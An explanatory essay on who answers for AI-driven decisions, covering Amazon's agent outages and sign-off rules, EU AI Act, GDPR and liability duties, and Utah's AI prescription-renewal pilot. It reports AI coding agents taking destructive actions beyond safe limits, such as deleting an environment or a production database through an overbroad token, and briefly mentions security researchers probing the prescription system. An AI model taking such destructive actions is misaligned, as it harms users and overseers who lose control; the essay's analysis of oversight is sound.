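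SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports on an interview study that describes what accountability without control is like. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, who had all used an AI system regularly for at least three months. Some used the AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. For others it worked more like a manager, because its schedule or allocation became the default and they had to justify departing from it.

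The researchers call the third arrangement an "arbiter". The AI approves or refuses a loan, for example, and the worker has to explain the result to the customer. One worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could do differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

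The researchers chose the 16 as contrasting cases, so the study can't show how common each arrangement is. The comparison with Amazon's scheme is also limited, because the loan workers hadn't deployed the AI themselves, as the owner Brandwine describes has. It is fairer when a manager tells an employee to run an agent, or when someone inherits 12 agents from a colleague who has left.

Amazon's own outages give some support to the worry about blame. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that several reports attributed two AWS outages in December 2025 to an AI coding tool that had permission to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon called the outages "extremely limited", and it has tended to describe such incidents as access problems. That description may be accurate, but it shifts attention from the tool to whoever set the permissions. A commentator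 at Last Week in AWS accused the company of working harder to defend its AI's reputation than its engineers'. He had not used Amazon's coding tool at scale and was judging only the company's response.

### Naming a person and governing the system

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that saying agents decide things makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance will fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are low. These results are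 the opinions of a small group of specialists and aren't evidence that one form of governance works better than another.

The article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can produce a name much more easily than it can work out everyone's share of the accountability. At 100,000 actions a day, only software can attach a name to every decision, and the name then proves only that someone's account was linked to the agent.

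Agents often work in chains, which makes shares of accountability harder to determine. One model may draft a plan, a second fetch data, and a third program carry out a payment. A paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes from one step to the next. Amazon's logs partly address this by keeping a person's identity attached throughout. But having her name on the earlier steps gave the engineer in the database example no more influence over the last one.

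AIhub attributes the same "accountability vacuum" to three causes: no single person controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing law and ethics don't fit the ways these systems fail. Amazon's logs help with the first cause and its permission limits help with the second, but a company's internal rules can't fill gaps in the law. A group at Harvard proposes a legal test based on control, which would sort agents much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, and would hold whoever actually controls the agent liable. Under that test, the platform team would often be liable ahead of the engineer.

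### A framework with four layers

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose a broader way of dividing responsibility for applications built on large language models. They reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents, and organised the results into a "layered accountability architecture framework". Its four layers are provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Clear roles, traceable records and continuous monitoring apply to all four.

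In the case of the deleted database, provenance would cover which model the agent ran on and what its developer had changed. Application logic would cover the tools and instructions around the model, probably including the token and the missing confirmation. Human oversight would cover who was supposed to check the agent, what they could see and whether they could stop it. Governance and redress would cover what happens to the people who suffered the loss.

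Amazon's scheme is weakest at that last layer. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat accountability as a relation between someone who answers and a forum that can judge them. Under Brandwine's proposal, the forum is the owner's employer. PocketOS's customers lost their reservation records and needed their data back or compensation, so an engineer's accountability to her manager would do them little good.

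LAAF also requires a company to record why it chose its threshold for flagging doubtful outputs, which would help the owner. A threshold that flags more errors also raises more false alarms, so whoever picks it decides which mistakes the company will tolerate. If the platform team had been required to justify a token that could delete anything, someone might have noticed the danger before an agent found it.

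The framework is untested. Chaturvedi and colleagues call it a synthesis of the evidence "rather than a validated artefact", and they found that researchers had argued for most of the underlying mechanisms without measuring them. Amazon uses its scheme every day, but Brandwine claims better results without giving a figure. To compare the two, a company could plant the same faulty permission in several teams' projects and record which teams found it, how long they took, and whether the person who found it had the authority to fix it.

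### Senior sign-off after the outages

Amazon expanded human-in-the-loop review three months before Brandwine criticised it. In March 2026, its e-commerce division met with engineers about a series of outages. The briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times* and summarised by PC Gamer, described a "trend of incidents" and listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

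Amazon played down the role of AI. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company said only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton nevertheless confirms the additional senior reviews.

Neither sign-off nor an activity log deals well with that incident. The log would correctly show that the engineer made the change, but it would omit the agent's advice unless Amazon also recorded it. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only if she knew the wiki was out of date. The better remedy is to give each wiki page an owner who has to keep it current or delete it.

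Sign-off also takes a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose one of them reviews the work of eight colleagues, who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes a change, the reviews fill her eight-hour day. If AI tools then raise her colleagues' output by half, she needs 12 hours and will start to skim. PC Gamer reports that Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. One long-serving employee said the workload was growing and problems were "piling up".

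Labelling work as an AI agent's may not make reviewers more careful. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor, which found that managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. The study looked at documents, not code, but a senior engineer reading her thirtieth change of the day could easily react the same way.

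Sign-off and end-to-end accountability are compatible in principle, because approving a change is separate from answering for it afterwards. A senior engineer could review the few changes capable of taking down the shop, and the owners of the agents would remain responsible for everything else. But according to PC Gamer, the March rule covers every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer, so it requires the kind of repeated approval that Brandwine expects people to do badly.

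The two also conflict if Amazon doesn't define what the signature means. When an approved change causes an outage, the junior engineer who used the agent can say a senior colleague approved it, and the senior engineer can say she had 15 minutes to review it and didn't choose the agent. Amazon could prevent this by stating on the approval form what the senior engineer must check, such as whether the team can reverse the change, and making the agent's owner responsible for the rest.

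## How European law divides duties among developer, deployer and reviewer

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that builds AI software for sorting job applications and the employer that uses it. The Act gives no duties to the employee who checks the software's output, although several of its rules depend on that employee.

Suppose a software company sells a hiring filter, and a supermarket chain uses it to sort 600 applications for a store manager job. The filter scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to reject. One applicant has eight years' experience as a deputy manager, described in the right-hand column of her CV. The filter reads only the left-hand column and gives her 31. A recruiter sees "31, reject" and confirms it. That day, the recruiter confirms 495 of the filter's 500 recommended rejections.

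### When the duties start

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment. The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a few countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points by the time the amendment passed.

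Some filters may remain exempt from the high-risk requirements even after the new date. If a software company sells the first copy of a filter before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that rebuilds its filter every few months can't rely on this exemption for long, but the rule gives developers a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would show recruiters more information.

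A developer whose system is on the list can also argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format, but the developer must document that assessment. The exemption doesn't cover a filter that scores people, because the Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk.

### What the developer must build in

*Article 14*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the developer's main duty towards the reviewer. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the software, identify others for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system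 safely.

A screen that shows only "31, reject" probably fails this test. The recruiter can override the recommendation, but she has no way to notice that the filter has misread the CV. If the developer also displayed the facts the filter had extracted, she would see "management experience: 0 years" next to a CV that lists eight years of it. The change would take little work, and people are good at spotting this kind of error.

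Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether oversight of a given system is effective. The wording on automation bias is especially easy to satisfy. A warning at the top of the screen might be enough, but a recruiter who knew about automation bias still couldn't see the missing column.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The Act does not require a second reviewer in hiring, where a second recruiter would add little if she saw the same screen as the first.

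### What the employer must give the recruiter

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer may otherwise organise its staff as it likes. The table compares these duties, and those in Article 14, with the five things a reviewer needs to check outputs effectively.

| What the recruiter needs | Developer's duty (Article 14) | Employer's duty (Article 26) |
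|---|---|---|
| To see the error | Make output interpretable and malfunctions noticeable | Choose someone competent and trained |
| Time to look | None stated | "Necessary support", which may include time |
| Authority to refuse | Make it possible to override or reverse the output | Give her the authority |
| A reason to refuse | None stated | None stated |
| Attention | Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | None stated |

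If the recruiter did nothing else for eight hours, she had 58 seconds for each of the 500 recommended rejections. A regulator could reasonably say that so little time is not the necessary support, but the employer could reply that the Act sets no minimum. Neither article expressly forbids an employer to appraise recruiters on how often they agree with the filter, as naviHealth appraised its case managers on their patients' length of stay. The best argument against such appraisals is that a recruiter who risks her job by overriding the filter has no real authority to do so.

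Neither article specifies how carefully the recruiter must check. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) similarly criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the person in the loop should be. In her account, companies often give the job to senior staff they laid off and then rehired as contractors. The lack of a standard partly protects the recruiter, since the Act doesn't fine her for a bad check. But her employer can still discipline her, and without a written standard it can decide afterwards what she should have noticed.

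The Omnibus also weakened a more general training duty. Since February 2025, developers and deployers of any AI system had had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stronger requirement of competence remains, but it won't apply to the supermarket until December 2027.

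Article 26 does require the employer to act on what its reviewers find. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the filter, and it must monitor how the filter works. If it has reason to think the filter endangers people's fundamental rights, it must stop using the filter and inform the developer and the authorities. The supermarket may have to do this, for example, if the recruiter notices that the filter nearly always misreads CVs in a format common in one country.

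### When the employer becomes the developer

*Article 25* makes a deployer take over the developer's duties in three situations:

| What the supermarket does | Why it becomes the provider |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the filter | It markets or uses a high-risk system under its own name |
| Retrains the filter on its past hiring decisions | It may have substantially modified a high-risk system |
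| Uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs | It has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose |

If the employer only adds its name to the system, a contract can divide the duties differently. Retraining is harder to classify because not every change counts as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on which changes do, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

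Using a chatbot is probably the easiest way for a company to take on a developer's duties by accident. If a manager pastes 600 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best 20, her company may become responsible for the documentation, testing and oversight design of a high-risk system, even though she has no practical way to redesign the chatbot.

When a company takes over in this way, the original developer must help it. Under the Omnibus, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore ban the use of its system for hiring in its terms of use, and a customer who ignores the ban will have all the duties but little of the information needed to fulfill them. That seems fair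 to the chatbot company, which never offered a hiring tool, but it doesn't help the applicants.

### The explanation the applicant can demand

Under Article 86, a rejected applicant has a right to an explanation if the deployer based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Freshfields, a law firm, cites rejected job applicants as an example of people who may have this right.

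The supermarket could write that its filter had scored her 31 out of 100 because it found no management experience, and that a recruiter had confirmed the rejection. She would spot the mistake at once. If it instead wrote that software had assisted its recruiters, who had assessed every application against the requirements of the job, she would learn almost nothing. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which the vaguer letter would not do. Even a good explanation doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

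It isn't clear when this right begins. An Austrian manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026, but that was before the Omnibus. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amended timetable postpones only part of Chapter III of the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also limits the delay to Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The supermarket could argue that its filter won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and a court would have to decide.

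Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides it for decisions made solely by automated means. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 is probably most useful for decisions in which a person took a real part. For solely automated decisions, the applicant can turn to the GDPR if she can show that the recruiter's click did not amount to real involvement.

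### When a score is the decision

The leading case on that question began with a loan refusal in Germany. A bank turned down a person whom the court called OQ, who then asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had worked out the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the restriction on solely automated decisions. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for the article to apply. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the bank refused credit "in almost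 all cases" when the score was poor. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Michalsons).

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

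The ruling makes it much harder for the supermarket to say simply that a human decided, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the software company did. SCHUFA collected data about people and scored them for its own business, whereas a company that supplies a hiring filter usually handles applicants' data on the employer's instructions. Where it does, a court might well treat the automated decision as the employer's. Either way, the recruiter's click would not settle whether a human made the decision.

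The court didn't say what percentage of agreement would show that a decision draws "strongly" on a score, so the recruiter's 99% agreement rate can't settle the question alone. A better test would have other recruiters read the same CVs without the scores. If they rejected 480, the first recruiter may have exercised real judgement and happened to agree with the filter. If they rejected only 300, the filter probably accounted for most of the first recruiter's other 195 rejections.

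Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban exempts decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Part of European law's remedy for a token human check is therefore a second human check. In this example the second check could work well, because anyone who opened the CV would find the missing experience in less than a minute.

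Some of this may change. The Court of Justice sent OQ's case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring applied. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in August 2026, according to White & Case.

### What product liability covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before then remain under the 1985 directive.

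The injured person can sue the manufacturer, which for software means the developer. She can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model inside the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. Claims against a deployer that only uses the product depend on other laws, because it doesn't count as a manufacturer.

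The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Under its preamble, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim. The applicant lost a chance of a job, so she isn't covered. If the rejection had caused diagnosed depression, that would count as a recognised harm. But she would still have to show that the filter was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a hiring filter's faults usually don't concern safety.

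A patient would be in a much better position. Suppose screening software gives a tumour a low risk score, a radiologist clears the woman, and the cancer spreads. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the software was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
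- she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 14 of the AI Act would probably count as one of those mandatory safety rules once it applies to medical devices in August 2028. A display that hides what the radiologist needs to see could then help the patient prove her case. If a defect and the radiologist's mistake together cause the harm, the developer is still liable to the patient for all of it and has to pursue the hospital separately, much as a British insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car accident before seeking the money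 from whoever was at fault.

All of this depends on national legislation. The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their law, and Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. Countries have little freedom to change the main rules, but whether a victim gets money for pain and distress still depends on national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay. Before suing, a patient has to check what the country has enacted and when it took effect.

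### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It dealt with claims based on fault, and could have covered lost jobs and discrimination where national law allowed compensation. Courts could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. In some cases they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output, a link that is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

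The proposal might not have helped the applicant anyway. Its preamble left out cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the harmful decision, on the grounds that a claimant could trace such harm to the person in the ordinary way. The supermarket would have said that the recruiter decided, and the applicant would have had to argue, much as in the SCHUFA case, that the recruiter had merely passed on the filter's decision. The applicant could thus have lost the proposal's help with evidence, which she needed to prove that the human check was nominal.

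Without the proposal, the EU has no common rules on evidence or causation for fault-based claims about AI. The applicant has to rely on the law of the country where she applied and on more general EU rules.

### Whether the applicant's loss is covered

She may be able to use discrimination law. EU rules protect job applicants from discrimination by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A preference for single-column CVs isn't discrimination in itself. But if two-column CVs are standard among applicants of one ethnic origin, the filter could discriminate against them indirectly, even if the supermarket didn't intend it. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

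Getting those facts is difficult. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose any information as a possible sign of discrimination.

The GDPR gives her another route, because it requires personal data to be accurate and the filter recorded eight years of experience as none. She can claim for financial loss or distress, but she would have to prove that a breach of the regulation caused it, and the amount may be small. Suppose the supermarket would have interviewed her along with 19 equally good candidates, and the job paid €6,000 a year more than her present one. With a 1 in 20 chance of getting it, her expected loss in the first year is €300, which few people would go to court to recover.

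The same fault may do a lot of harm in total. If the software company's customers process a million applications a year and the filter misreads 2% of them, it misjudges 20,000 people. A regulator is better placed than any one applicant to notice and act. Once the high-risk duties apply, a developer or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but that money goes to the state. The applicant is most likely to benefit if the supermarket corrects the mistake while the job is still open.

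### Who holds the evidence

Each of these routes faces the same practical objection. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the technical evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Developers also update hosted models, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently by autumn.

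The supermarket's log might contain the applicant's CV, her score of 31 and the recruiter's click. Only the software company's servers held the extracted text, which was missing a column. Under Article 26, a deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the applicant complains in the seventh month, after the developer has updated its filter, nobody may be able to reproduce the result.

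European law only partly answers the objection. The SCHUFA ruling can put the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score, but only when the decision counts as solely automated. The Product Liability Directive can force a developer to disclose evidence, but only in claims for the harms it covers. The Omnibus's list of documents and failure modes helps companies that become providers, but ordinary deployers depend on the developer's instructions for use. The supermarket would therefore have a clearer right to be told about known faults if it had put its own name on the filter, because it would then be a provider.

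A contract could solve much of the problem. The supermarket could refuse to buy the filter unless each score came with the model version, the threshold and the facts extracted from the CV. It could then keep those records for as long as an applicant can sue. Records for 600 applications would take up little space. The software company could hardly claim that the extracted facts were a trade secret, since they came from the applicant. Small employers have less bargaining power, so regulators may have to require such records.

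Records won't always show why a large model ranked one complete, correctly read CV below another, and even the model's developer may not be able to explain it. In that case, the employer should have someone assess the application again without the score. This takes longer than producing a plausible explanation, but it gives the applicant a decision that someone can defend.

In the United States, a rejected applicant has got further by suing the developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges in *Mobley v. Workday* that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them, with one rejection arriving within an hour, in the middle of the night. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged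 that its software took part in the decisions instead of merely applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. By early 2026 no court had ruled on whether the software discriminated. American federal law gives Mobley no equivalent of Article 14 or Article 86, but as a plaintiff he can demand evidence from the developer.

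## Utah's automated prescription renewals and the developer's insurance

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The developer, the New York health company Doctronic, has insured the system against malpractice claims. The state planned to remove the doctor's approval in stages, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal as of August.

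### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's professional licensing division and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

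Suppose a patient wants to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. She also answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

The system must pass her case to a physician if the records conflict, the case is complex, or her symptoms suggest that the drug is harming her. She can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The automatic triggers work only if the system detects the problem, so they offer little protection against errors it makes with high confidence.

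Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not test results or doctor's notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) plays down this gap because the list of eligible drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the memo gives kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests as examples of what fuller records would add. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It feared that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah's adults.

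### How review tapers off

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 is human-in-the-loop review, while phase 3 is closer to human-over-the-loop supervision. The state later changed the first threshold from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, so doctors will review far more renewals before the system works alone. The AI office must also approve each move to phase 2. Accounts of phase 2 differ. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in that phase.

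The signed agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Nolla Health, whose AI system prescribes acne creams. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can reduce review only after its system reaches 95% agreement and misses no case it should have stopped.

Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late November the state's website still listed the company among its refill pilots, but it showed no extension and described any continuation as the office's decision.

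### What 250 reviewed renewals can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals in a group and find none wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will often get through 250 cases without one. The 95% upper bound is the error rate, p, at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.2%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

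| Renewals reviewed, none wrong | Upper bound on error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But 250 cases are too few to reliably reveal a rare fault. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, doctors who never miss an error have only a 22% chance of seeing a dangerous one among 250.

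The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they caught only 58%, as doctors did when the AI failed in the heart-sound trial, the upper bound would rise to about 2%, or 2,000 errors in 100,000 renewals.

Grouping the drugs helps, but the groups are broad. The agreement's list sorts drugs into nine classes, and the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs. If the state uses those classes, doctors might see an average of six renewals of each cardiovascular drug before the whole class moves to phase 2, and perhaps no renewals of the least common ones. The first patients may also be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones. The result also applies only to the version of the software that the doctors reviewed.

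### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and the state counted 97% of the recommendations as appropriate because at least one of the two doctors approved.

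Out of 1,000 requests, the system would have recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor would have approved about 655 of them (91%). The second would have approved another 43, bringing the total to 97% and leaving about 22 that neither approved. Those 22 weren't necessarily dangerous, since a missing blood test may turn out normal. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had doubts about, so this check could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also have sent the second doctor a sample of the approved cases. The choice of measure matters because only the 97% rate would meet the 95% standard set for Nolla.

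Doctors also thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution in a new system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients time, but it would change the error rate that the first reviews had measured.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reading its summary might have had no way to know that a patient on blood thinners had hit her head.

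### What sampling and incident reports would have to add

If Doctronic renews 100,000 prescriptions a year in phase 3, doctors would review 5,000 of them in a 5% sample. That is enough to measure fairly rare errors, but it leaves 95,000 renewals unreviewed, and a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor finds a mistake. If a software update raised the error rate to 1%, the next month's sample of about 417 would almost certainly include a wrong renewal, but around 83 patients would have received one by then.

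Most reviews in a purely random sample would also be of common, low-risk drugs. Doctronic could review a larger share of blood thinner renewals and weight the results accordingly. It should also plant known errors in the sample to measure what share of them the reviewers catch.

Reviewing renewal decisions can't show what happened to patients afterward. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke may not connect it with a renewal two months earlier, and her hospital has no reason to tell Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. That is mildly reassuring, but doctors were still checking every renewal, so it provides almost no evidence about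 how safe the system is without them.

Utah could instead ask patients to let researchers link their renewals to hospital records. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because some people on blood thinners bleed even when a doctor prescribes carefully. If 25 in 1,000 Doctronic patients bled seriously in a year, researchers could learn little from that figure without knowing the rate among similar patients who renewed through a clinic. They could also detect a benefit. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take medicines as prescribed, and easier renewals might prevent some of those deaths.

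### Physicians' and security researchers' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

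The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That answered the call for an immediate suspension, but it doesn't justify ending physician review, which the board feared would happen. The AI office's memo has a better reply, which is that doctors often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. The board was comparing the system with a careful consultation that many patients don't get.

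The memo concedes that this comparison has limits. Pharmacists see patients in person and may know their history. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas Doctronic's system can't. In May the AI office proposed extra safeguards for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days.

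An outside team of security researchers attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The AI office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stop the system from dispensing controlled substances. The assurance about typical users doesn't cover people who try to break the system. If the first 250 patients are all honest, a clean result won't show how the system handles someone who has learned which answers get a drug approved. Anyone who finds a weakness can share it online, so it may cause many errors.

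### Whose name is on the prescription

Each renewal carries the name and licence of a physician employed by Doctronic, and the state presents that physician as an accountable practitioner behind every order. In phase 3, however, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who never saw them, much as an Amazon engineer's name is attached to actions she never reviewed.

In the agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor who only serves as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This does not stop an injured patient from suing the doctor. The promise is fair to the doctor, but it weakens the claim that a licensed person answers for each renewal.

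The patient can sue Doctronic too, because the agreement leaves all her legal remedies intact. But the company's terms of service made that harder. In May the AI office found that the terms disclaimed all liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal, so a patient who renewed one drug every month would have paid $24 in six months and could have recovered at most $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office now states on its website that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

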